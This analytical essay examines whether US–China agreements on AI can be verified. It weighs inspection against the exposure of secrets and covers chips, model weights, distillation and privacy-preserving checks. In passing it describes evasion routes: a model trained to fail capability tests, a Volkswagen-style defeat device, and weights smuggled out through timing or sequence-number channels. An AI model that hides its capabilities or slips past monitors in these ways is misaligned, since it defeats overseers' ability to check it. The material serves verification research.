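Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of guilt. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that without a deal, everyone in the model knows that the state will arm, yet it still keeps inspectors out, purely to protect its position in a future conflict.

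Some of the model's assumptions are generous: that both states know the odds and the stakes, that inspections cost almost nothing to run, and that inspectors may miss cheating but never report cheating that did not happen. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, though a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. An AI inspectorate could have a high rate if it mistook restarted training runs for cheating.

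### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on Iraq after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The interwar case is the clearest because the same governments made different choices for different weapons. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls.

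Armies and air forces were harder to limit. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspection would probably have worked, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1918 with some success. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. British ministers also worried that France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might stop believing in it if inspectors revealed the shortages. No limits on land or air forces followed.

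In Iraq, the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security, at a time when Washington was trying to have him overthrown. On this account, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded because negotiators narrowed the inspections. American engineers devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

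Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. In a later paper, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe instead credit the Soviet Union's move to underground silos, which meant its missiles no longer looked like rockets for space launches. Both changes probably helped. For AI, the first explanation favours building better sensors, while the second supports writing rules about things that are already easy to tell apart.

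The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and the three settings were hand-picked.

### Would better inspection be enough?

Most opposition to this theory comes from other explanations of why arms control fails, rather than from direct replies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its opponents want to overturn it. If so, the two sides share no gain that inspectors could protect.

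This goes too far as a general rule, since hostile states have signed agreements. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. But her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers and deals between states with fairly good relations, so it is weaker evidence about bitter rivals than the total suggests.

A more damaging objection is to the model's assumption that detection brings punishment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. Washington took five years to go from accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty to giving notice of withdrawal, which gives this complaint some support. A delay that long would make detection almost useless against a three-month training run.

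John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments have pursued arms control for advantage, a motive the theory plays down, as well as for disarmament and stability. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government set on superiority should want it at the lowest cost, and so should still prefer a deal. I find this persuasive for a government content with its present lead, but less so for one that expects to widen its lead by racing.

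### Can inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

How severe the trade-off is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) proposes two measures of it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, given how the technology looks, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspectors need more access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and each visit reveals more when the technology is widely used.

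| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Intrusive inspection of a narrow activity: nuclear fuel |
| **Many uses** | National technical means or restricted visits: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone", with almost no prospect of a verified deal: cyber weapons, recent drones |

Nuclear power shows why the second measure matters. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But such plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. States could therefore accept highly intrusive inspections.

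In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s satellites served both armies and shipping companies, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the United States could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

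Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods. By their own coding, 23 periods strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The result is impressive, but the same two people judged both the technologies and the outcomes. The dead zone contains only five periods, and one of them is for the motor vehicle, which hardly anyone has wanted to ban.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because it scores about as badly as a technology can on both measures. The same chips can train a model for a hospital or an air force, and converting from one use to the other may take only a new set of instructions. The signs of a military purpose would lie inside a system's code, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. AI is also spreading through armies and economies at once, so inspecting one system could reveal how many others work.

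However, this prediction extends the theory beyond the cases Vaynman and Volpe tested, which weakens it. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and propulsion, and they describe AI as an "enabling technology". The closest cases they tested are cyber weapons and drones, for which governments considered limits but did not agree on any.

Whether a state gains also depends on the rule being inspected. A duty to announce training runs above 10²⁶ operations applies to an air force and a hospital alike, so inspectors would not have to work out what a model was for. They would still have to tell training from other computing, and they would still see too much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors confirming the amount of compute in a data centre could also learn about its hardware, vulnerabilities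 and security systems. A rule on the size of training runs therefore makes detection easier but leaves most of the exposure in place. The promise that Trump and Xi made about military decisions would neither make detection easier nor reduce exposure.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities where a technology falls in the dead zone. The US–China incident channel comes close to this. Because states can respond only after the damage is done, such limits offer little reassurance to a government that fears one decisive defeat.

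### An illustrative calculation

A short formula shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that an open race is worth 0 to a state. Joining a body in which rivals inspect each other is then worth:

(1 − c)R − c(1 − d)L − E

Here c is the chance that the rival cheats, and d is the chance that inspectors detect the cheating in time. R is the gain from mutual restraint, L is the loss from undetected cheating, and E is the loss from exposing the state's secrets. If inspectors catch the rival in time, the two states go back to racing, which is worth 0. The state incurs E whether or not the rival cheats, because the inspections expose its secrets.

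The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The benefit of restraint, R, is 10, and the harm from undetected cheating, L, is 40, so the harm is four times the benefit.

| Inspection | c | d | E | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6 | −0.2 |
| Strong, with less exposure | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Strong, with less exposure, but more suspicion of the rival | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | −0.4 |

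With weak inspection, the state expects to gain 7 from restraint, lose 6 to undetected cheating and lose 0.5 from exposed secrets. Strong inspection cuts the expected loss from cheating to 1.2, but the added loss from exposed secrets is larger than this reduction, and the state no longer gains from joining. If better methods or narrower access reduce E to 2, strong inspection becomes by far the best choice.

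A belief in domination can undo this by raising E, because officials who think their rival is looking for targets will expect more harm from the same visit. If their estimate of E rises from 2 back to 6, the value of joining falls from 3.8 to −0.2. Soviet officials had this worry about uranium mines in 1946, and Iran has it about its bombed nuclear sites.

The belief that a rival is bent on supremacy can also raise c. Officials may consider the visits harmless but doubt that such a government would ever keep a promise to hold back. Doubling c from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the value from 3.8 to −0.4.

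These refusals look the same from outside but need different remedies. A government afraid of exposure might accept an inspection that protects its secrets better. Better protection isn't enough for a government that strongly expects its rival to cheat, because once c reaches 0.8, joining loses value even if E is zero. It needs a higher chance of detection or a reason to think better of its rival. Many officials who believe in domination will have both fears, and with c at 0.6 and E at 6, the value of joining drops to −4.4.

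Vaynman's book gives a reason not to treat c as fixed. She argues that intrusive inspection appeals to states that doubt a rival's intentions, since states sure of its bad faith sign nothing and states sure of its good faith manage with little or no monitoring. The formula gives a similar result. With c at 0.5 and E at 2, strong inspection is worth 1 and weak inspection −5.5, but with c at 0.9 neither is worth having. In her account, political upheaval inside a rival state often creates this doubt. In September 1987, three months before Reagan signed a treaty with extensive inspections, his advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

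AI may change the calculation most by raising L. Some people expect the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to gain a military lead that nobody could reverse. If L were 400 instead of 40, inspectors in the third row would need about a 96% chance of timely detection before a state gained from joining.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from this fear but reaches a hopeful conclusion because it also counts the dangers of racing, including war, loss of control over the AI, and a small domestic group using it to seize power. Its illustrative payoffs give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. R is therefore 9 and L is 1, so a state would gain from joining even without inspectors unless the chance of its rival cheating reached 90%. A government that fears subordination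 would reject those payoffs. Whether L is closer to 1 or to 400 depends on what a lone winner could do with its AI, and inspecting data centres can't settle that dispute.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assigns an open race the same value for both states, although a leader will usually value the race more than a follower does. If Washington valued racing at 5, it would lose by joining at 3.8. War on the Rocks, an American security publication, describes a long American habit of seeking treaties that lock in US advantages, and says Eisenhower's Open Skies plan promised the United States an intelligence windfall. One state's exposure cost can thus be another's main reason for proposing inspections.

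A state may also lose by staying outside. If members shared advanced chips only with each other, and a state lost 3 by being excluded, joining would be better even at the second row's −0.2. Refusal can arouse suspicion too, and the formula leaves out the benefit to a state of proving its innocence. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors from the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give the Soviets less reason to attack.

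Prestige is harder to quantify. It may have helped to bring China into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but pride can also lead a state to keep inspectors out. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. An inspection could humiliate those generals without helping an enemy, so their objection should not be counted in E.

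The people in a country who are harmed by what inspectors see are often not the ones who benefit from restraint. An AI company could lose trade secrets to an inspector while everyone, including its competitors, became safer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied against biological inspections for this reason, and proposes limiting data-centre visits to the largest clusters. Coe and Vaynman treat domestic opposition mainly as a result of the trade-off, since hawks demand access to the rival that their own side won't grant in return. But their model counts secrets that change the balance of power, and a company may fight just as hard to protect secrets that affect only its profits.

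Allies complicate the calculation. James Cameron of King's College London argues that American officials in the Cold War had to balance the interest they shared with Moscow against their promises to defend other countries. He recommends making arms control part of a broader political accommodation. Better relations could lower both c and E before any inspector arrived, though a government convinced that its rival wants domination may see the accommodation as a trick.

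## How do software and data differ from aid and hardware as things to verify?

Software and data are harder to verify than aid or hardware because their owner can copy them perfectly and change them within seconds, and because an inspector with full access may be able to take a complete copy. Officials who tracked coal shipments, uranium and missiles had these problems only mildly, if at all.

In the table, hardware means nuclear material, missiles and AI chips. Software means a model's weights as well as the code that runs them.

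| | Can it be counted? | Located? | Copied? | Altered after inspection? | Told apart by use? | Inspected without being given away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid** | Yes, in money and tonnes | Usually | No | Yes, by resale or diversion | Partly | Yes |
| **Hardware** | Yes | Yes, once declared | Only by building more | Slowly, but chips can switch tasks in seconds | Missiles well, nuclear material partly, chips poorly | Mostly |
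| **Software** | No, because copies cost almost nothing | No | Yes, perfectly | Yes, in seconds | Rarely | Not if the inspector has full access |
| **Data** | By size, but not by number of copies | No | Yes, perfectly | Yes, in seconds | Rarely | Not if the inspector has full access |

### Aid to a willing recipient

The United States provided about $13 billion of Marshall aid between 1948 and 1952, and it tracked much of the spending through special bank accounts. If a French power company bought American coal, for example, Washington paid the American exporter in dollars, and the power company paid the French government in francs. The French government deposited the francs in an account called a counterpart fund. Washington kept 5% for its own expenses in France, and the French government could spend the rest only on purposes that American officials had approved.

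The Economic Cooperation Administration, which ran the programme, kept a mission in each recipient country to negotiate over these funds and follow the goods. Recipient governments also had to publish quarterly reports on how they had used the aid. Britain used most of its fund to pay off government debt, while France invested heavily in industry. In 1948 American officials delayed releasing French funds to press the government to control its budget. Molotov had feared this kind of influence when he walked out of the Paris talks a year earlier.

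Auditors could follow a shipload of free coal to a power station, but inspecting the coal would not reveal whether the government spent the money it saved on its army.

Governments now rely on end-use checks, in which officials from the exporting country visit a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and uses them as promised. For the most sensitive American weapons, such as shoulder-fired missiles, officials check serial numbers against a list. The checks can fall behind schedule even when the recipient is friendly. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored weapons the United States had sent to Ukraine.

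These checks work because the recipient wants another delivery. The donor doesn't have to prove that anyone cheated, since it can stop supplying anyone who refuses a visit. Rival AI powers mostly lack this relationship because each builds its own models and isn't waiting for the other's help.

Trade in particular goods can also give a government a reason to admit a rival's inspectors. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department said it would restrict exports to companies whose governments blocked end-use checks. China's commerce ministry then allowed a series of visits, and that December the department removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of buyers it had been unable to verify. Beijing trusted American officials no more than before, but it admitted them because Chinese companies wanted the goods.

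This leverage shrinks as China buys fewer chips, because it then has less access to lose. Nvidia has stopped selling China its H200, the most advanced AI chip it was allowed to ship there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Straits Times reported that Bessent had already described a "paucity of orders" for the chip from Chinese buyers, who were trying to build their own supply.

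### Plutonium, missiles and chips

The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity, roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

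At each plant, inspectors use simple bookkeeping to work out whether anything is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks to pipes. The error is tiny in a small store, but a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone could therefore miss a diversion large enough for several bombs, which is one reason the IAEA also uses cameras and seals.

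Missiles are easier to count because they come in whole units. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers, and each used satellites to count the other's silos. Under the New START treaty of 2010, inspectors could also visit a base and count the warheads on a missile of their choice. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors could count them but learned little about their design.

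Physical measurements can distinguish missiles that look alike. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors used a neutron detector to check that a Soviet canister held a permitted SS-25, which carried one warhead, rather than a banned SS-20, which carried three. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes the success of such methods to physical measurements that trained experts could check independently against objective standards. The paper finds no equivalent that could detect harmful behaviour in an AI system in advance.

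AI chips have several of the same advantages, and a state can't make more of them without a very advanced factory. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments allowed it, and could install cameras to check that none left the data centres.

Chips are also harder to track than plutonium because they aren't radioactive, so passive detectors at a border won't detect them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Harack and colleagues add that armed forces that depend on chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing three bills on chip exports. Eastland reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren said they would include tagging every chip that leaves the United States "so we can tell what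 country it goes to". These tags would not cover chips that China makes itself.

Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies have rented American chips in data centres abroad and sent them work over the internet. Those chips never had to enter China, so an inspector who counted every chip in the country would have missed them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to block this practice, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

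A seal works well on a drum of uranium because the uranium can sit untouched for years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, reports more than 23,000 IAEA seals at nuclear facilities. Chips, by contrast, are useful only while they run, and they can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without anyone moving them. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

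Inspectors could also apply a version of the IAEA's bookkeeping to computing time. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden run. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A site with 32,000 chips has about 11.7 million chip-days in a year. If inspectors can account for 90% of them, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a secret run of that size, but if they can account for only 70%, the remaining 3.5 million are enough. Even at 90%, three such sites could pool their unaccounted chip-days and have enough for the run.

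### A trillion numbers on a portable drive

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It fits on one portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can move it in under half an hour. A copy costs about as much as the drive, whereas Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that creating the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

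If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium from a small store, the next stocktaking will show 8 kg missing, but someone can steal a model by copying it and leave the original in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research suggesting that the size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, presumably because a transfer of several terabytes stands out in network records. This is more useful to a company guarding against theft than to an inspector, because the company or government that keeps the records may also be the one hiding a copy.

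Even with all of a large model's code and weights, inspectors would not know what it could do. The code mostly describes general arithmetic, and the model's abilities depend on the weights, which are a trillion unlabelled numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a model do, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

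Inspectors could test the model instead. A test can prove that a model has an ability but is much worse at proving that it lacks one. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack may have needed a better question, more time or access to the right tools, or its developer may have trained it to fail. Harack and colleagues argue that governments face the same problem, because they can easily show that they have an AI capability but find it hard to show that they don't. An agreement to hold back depends on showing that a capability is absent.

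Volkswagen fooled inspectors with much simpler software, a program in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. About 11 million cars had the program when American regulators exposed it in 2015. The regulators had been testing Volkswagens in their laboratories for years, so physical access to the cars had not been enough to reveal the program.

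The model that inspectors test may also differ from the one a state uses. Inspectors can take a digital fingerprint of a file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the weights. A matching fingerprint a year later means the file hasn't changed. But inspectors can't tell from the fingerprint which file is running on the chips in the next building, or on a drone. An operator can adjust a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, for as little as thousands of dollars. An operator can also give the model new instructions or tools without changing the weights. Scher and Thiergart list ensuring that inspectors have the right model among the main difficulties of testing a rival's AI.

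Full access would ease some of these problems but create a worse one. Inspectors can examine a missile without acquiring it, but a complete copy of a model's weights gives them the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for methods that protect models, data and code from theft. Letting inspectors read files only in a guarded room would reduce the risk, but they might still learn training methods that took years to develop or find a weakness in a weapon's software.

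The country with the better models has more to lose and less to gain from this kind of inspection than its rival. In 1946 the Soviet Union, the weaker atomic power, had good reason to fear a survey of its mines. The United States may now have the stronger reason to refuse inspection of model weights, even if it thinks China is more likely to cheat.

### No inspectors for cyber weapons

Cyber weapons are the closest precedent for arms control over software, and no agreement gives inspectors access to them. Harack and colleagues explain that states can develop and stockpile them in secret, and that a victim often can't establish who carried out an attack. A state that broke an agreement might therefore go unpunished even after using the weapon.

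Showing a cyber weapon to a rival can also make it useless. Many of these weapons exploit a flaw in common software that is unknown to its maker. Once the rival's inspectors see the flaw, their government can fix it on its own computers and use it to attack others. A leak had a similar effect in 2017, when hackers published EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used to break into Windows computers. Within three months attackers had used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, which Western governments attributed to North Korea and Russia respectively.

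In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made the one notable cyber agreement between the United States and China, promising that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement had no inspectors, but security companies and intelligence agencies watched for break-ins at American companies. They reported fewer at first, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Outsiders could partly check the promise because it restricted attacks, which leave evidence on the victim's computers, but they could not have checked a promise about which hacking tools each government owned.

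Cyber weapons may be too discouraging a precedent for AI. A small team with laptops can write a cyber weapon, whereas frontier models still need data centers full of chips. Governments may also have avoided inspection because they wanted to keep their cyber weapons, in which case better methods of checking would not have changed their minds.

### Training data and the laws that guard it

A rule on data might forbid developers from training models on instructions for making pathogens, or on foreigners' medical records. To check compliance, inspectors would have to establish where the data came from and who has handled it since. Developers train the largest models on more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading day and night would need over 50,000 years to read them all.

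A computer can search a collection of this size for known documents, though it will have more trouble with paraphrases and translations. A developer can also delete a forbidden file before the inspectors arrive, and the finished weights don't include a list of what went into them. Inspectors would therefore also need a way to confirm that they were reading the same data the developer had used.

The data may also contain secrets unrelated to the rule. An air force's training images could show a rival what its sensors can detect and which targets it cares about. Removing names would protect the patients in hospital records, but no similar edit would make these images safe to show.

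National laws already restrict much of the access that inspectors would need. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 prohibits or restricts bulk transfers of Americans' health, financial, location and other sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. A treaty could create exceptions for inspectors, but each government would have to persuade its own security agencies to accept them.

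China has relaxed restrictions like these before. For more than a decade it kept American inspectors away from the working papers of Chinese accounting firms, partly on grounds of state secrecy. Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges if this continued. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the papers. As with the export checks of the same year, the United States controlled something that Chinese companies wanted. But company accounts are much less sensitive than military data, so the case doesn't show that Beijing would open everything if the incentive were large enough.

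### The distillation dispute of 2026

Distillation lets a developer acquire some of a model's abilities without its weights or original training data. The developer sends questions to a stronger model, keeps the best answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them, so only text crosses the border.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. Reuters found the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

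A project like this is very small by the standards of AI development. Even if each example ran to 5,000 words, the set would fill only about a third of a gigabyte. Engineers usually estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training on the set three times would take about 10²⁰ operations. That is a millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold used in earlier examples, and eight chips could do it in about eight hours.

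On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies used proxy services called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call it the core of these companies' development strategy.

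The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, Xinhua reported. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The spokesperson also described the advisory as further proof that Washington wants technological hegemony and a monopoly on compute. The ministry offered to discuss AI on equal terms, but threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a reason to act against Chinese companies.

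The two governments had sounded closer in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. The official also said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

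To ban the most aggressive distillation, the United States and China would first have to define it, which the United States has not yet done for itself. A bill introduced in Congress in October 2026 would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with companies to define "AI distillation attacks" within 180 days, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).

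Inspectors would then need records from both countries. American companies have logs of the questions and answers, but the proxies can hide who sent the questions. Chinese developers know what they trained their models on. A mathematics question looks the same whether a student or a developer sends it, and it becomes part of distillation only if someone later trains a model on the answer. Matching the two sets of records might settle individual cases, but it would expose American customers' conversations and Chinese training data. Neither government is likely to permit that while the United States accuses China of theft and China accuses the United States of monopolistic behavior.

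Through distillation, a country can gain useful abilities from a rival without receiving anything that customs officers could stop or inspectors could count. Chips still matter because, as Reuters notes, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

### Why most proposals start with chips

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and computations because, as Harack and colleagues find, data and algorithms are harder to govern. The number of chips in the world is also finite, so each chip inspectors can account for leaves less room for cheating. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, describes chips as the counterpart of the uranium and plutonium in nuclear agreements. It reports researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying AI could become about as manageable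 as successful nuclear verification if states focus on hardware and prepare the methods early. Some of those methods would use the chips themselves to check a computation without revealing its contents.

The review also notes that nuclear agreements have no direct parallel to the release of a trained model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without repeating the training, and controls on new training runs would not recover copies already downloaded.

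Researchers narrow the task further to make it practical. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which lets them exclude smaller users. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and leaves open whether someone could use those to break an agreement.

An inspectorate with this scope would have missed the project in Shanghai. It would also miss most fine-tuning and would not learn what the larger models were for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified limit on operations might not reduce the danger that led states to adopt it.

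A limit on compute will also go out of date. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its measure because the physics does not change, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations set in 2026 would have to fall to a sixteenth of that, about 6 × 10²⁴, by 2030 to cover the same ability. Each time the parties lowered the limit, inspectors would have more and smaller sites to watch.

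Gaps in what inspectors could see would also favour China. Chinese developers have used distillation and more efficient methods to compensate for having fewer advanced chips, and a limit on large training runs would not restrict either. That could make such a limit easier for Beijing to accept than its complaints about a compute monopoly suggest. It could also make it harder to win support for the limit in Washington, where officials regard distillation as the main reason China has been catching up.

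## Can AI rules be checked without giving a rival the secrets?

Rules about what large data centres compute can probably be checked without revealing secrets to a rival, but only with equipment that hardly anyone has built yet. Researchers have designed checks that would let a rival's inspectors learn whether a computation complied with the rule and almost nothing else. The prototypes that developers had described by December 2026 covered at most one rack of chips, and no two rival governments were known to have tried one together.

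Privacy-preserving verification is the general name for these designs, which confirm a claim about a system without showing the inspector its secrets. They aim to reduce what an inspection exposes while keeping a high chance of detecting cheating.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Nuclear scientists faced this problem first. When a state dismantles warheads under a treaty, the other side wants to know that each object is a real warhead. A detailed radiation measurement could confirm this, but it would also reveal the design. A sealed device called an information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices together from 1996 to 2002, but never used them under a treaty.

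An information barrier is useful only if both sides trust it. The warhead's owner could have rigged the box to show green, and the inspectors could have hidden a recorder inside. Researchers at Princeton therefore looked for a method that never records the secret image. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods (proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true), describes the procedure. The owner first exposes two films with the negative of a warhead's radiographic image and seals them in boxes. Radiation then passes through an object onto each film. If the object matches, its positive image cancels the negative and the film comes out flat grey.

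A dishonest owner could prepare a negative to match a dummy warhead. But if the inspectors choose which box goes behind the dummy and which goes behind a real warhead, the cheating fails half the time. After ten rounds, the owner's chance of escaping detection is about one in a thousand. The researchers' laboratory tests used metal cubes in place of warheads.

An ideal check reveals only whether a warhead is genuine or a hoax, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). The paper adds that comparing a warhead with a reference warhead is worthless if the reference is a fake. Designers of AI checks have adopted the same kind of one-word result, and they also face the problem of trusting the equipment. They have the advantage that a second computer can repeat a computation. But unlike a warhead,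 which stays the same during the inspection, a data centre handles millions of messages a second and can change its work at any moment.

### One data centre, from the chip count to the verdict

Suppose a state declares that it uses a site with 32,000 chips only to answer customers' questions with a model it has registered, and not to train any models. A rival could check this in five steps.

| Step | What the inspectors learn | What the host has to trust |
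|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | How many there are, of what type, and where | That the visitors and their cameras record nothing else |
| Seal a record of the traffic | A stream of codes and the times they arrived | Optical equipment that it can watch |
| Pick a sample | Nothing new | That the choice is random |
| Rerun the sample | Nothing directly | A data centre that the rival helps to run |
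| Report the result | Pass or fail | That the tests have no hidden purpose |

Counting the chips needs no new technology, but it reveals the site's location, which armed forces will mind most. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and keep monitoring after the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. They also advise states to keep AI facilities apart from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors counting chips do not see it.

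*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that could create the sealed record. It would sit on the cables between the chips and the outside world and make a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each message. Nobody can reconstruct a message from its hash, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes. The host would store the messages for as long as the agreement required, and could not later replace them with invented ones because the hashes would no longer match.

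The host also needs to know that its secrets are not leaving along with the hashes. A passive splitter diverts some of the light in the inspectors' optical fibre to the host's own equipment, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is passing through. This design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues wanted to avoid a shared chip because a capable state could hide a malicious circuit in one, and no single known technique gives enough assurance that this hasn't happened.

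The inspectors worry that an operator might train a secret model and send it out hidden in ordinary traffic, for example in the tiny delays between messages or in the sequence numbers that computers attach to them. The gateway would even out the delays and replace the numbers with random ones, which the two sides would generate together so that neither could choose them. The operator could still train a model in secret but could not send it out of the building, provided that guards made sure there was no other cable or transmitter.

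Some information would probably still leak. At 1,000 bytes a second, an operator would need about 63 years to smuggle out a 2-terabyte model. But smuggling out a third of a gigabyte of a secret model's answers, roughly the size of the distillation set assembled in Shanghai, would take only four days, and those answers could help train another model elsewhere.

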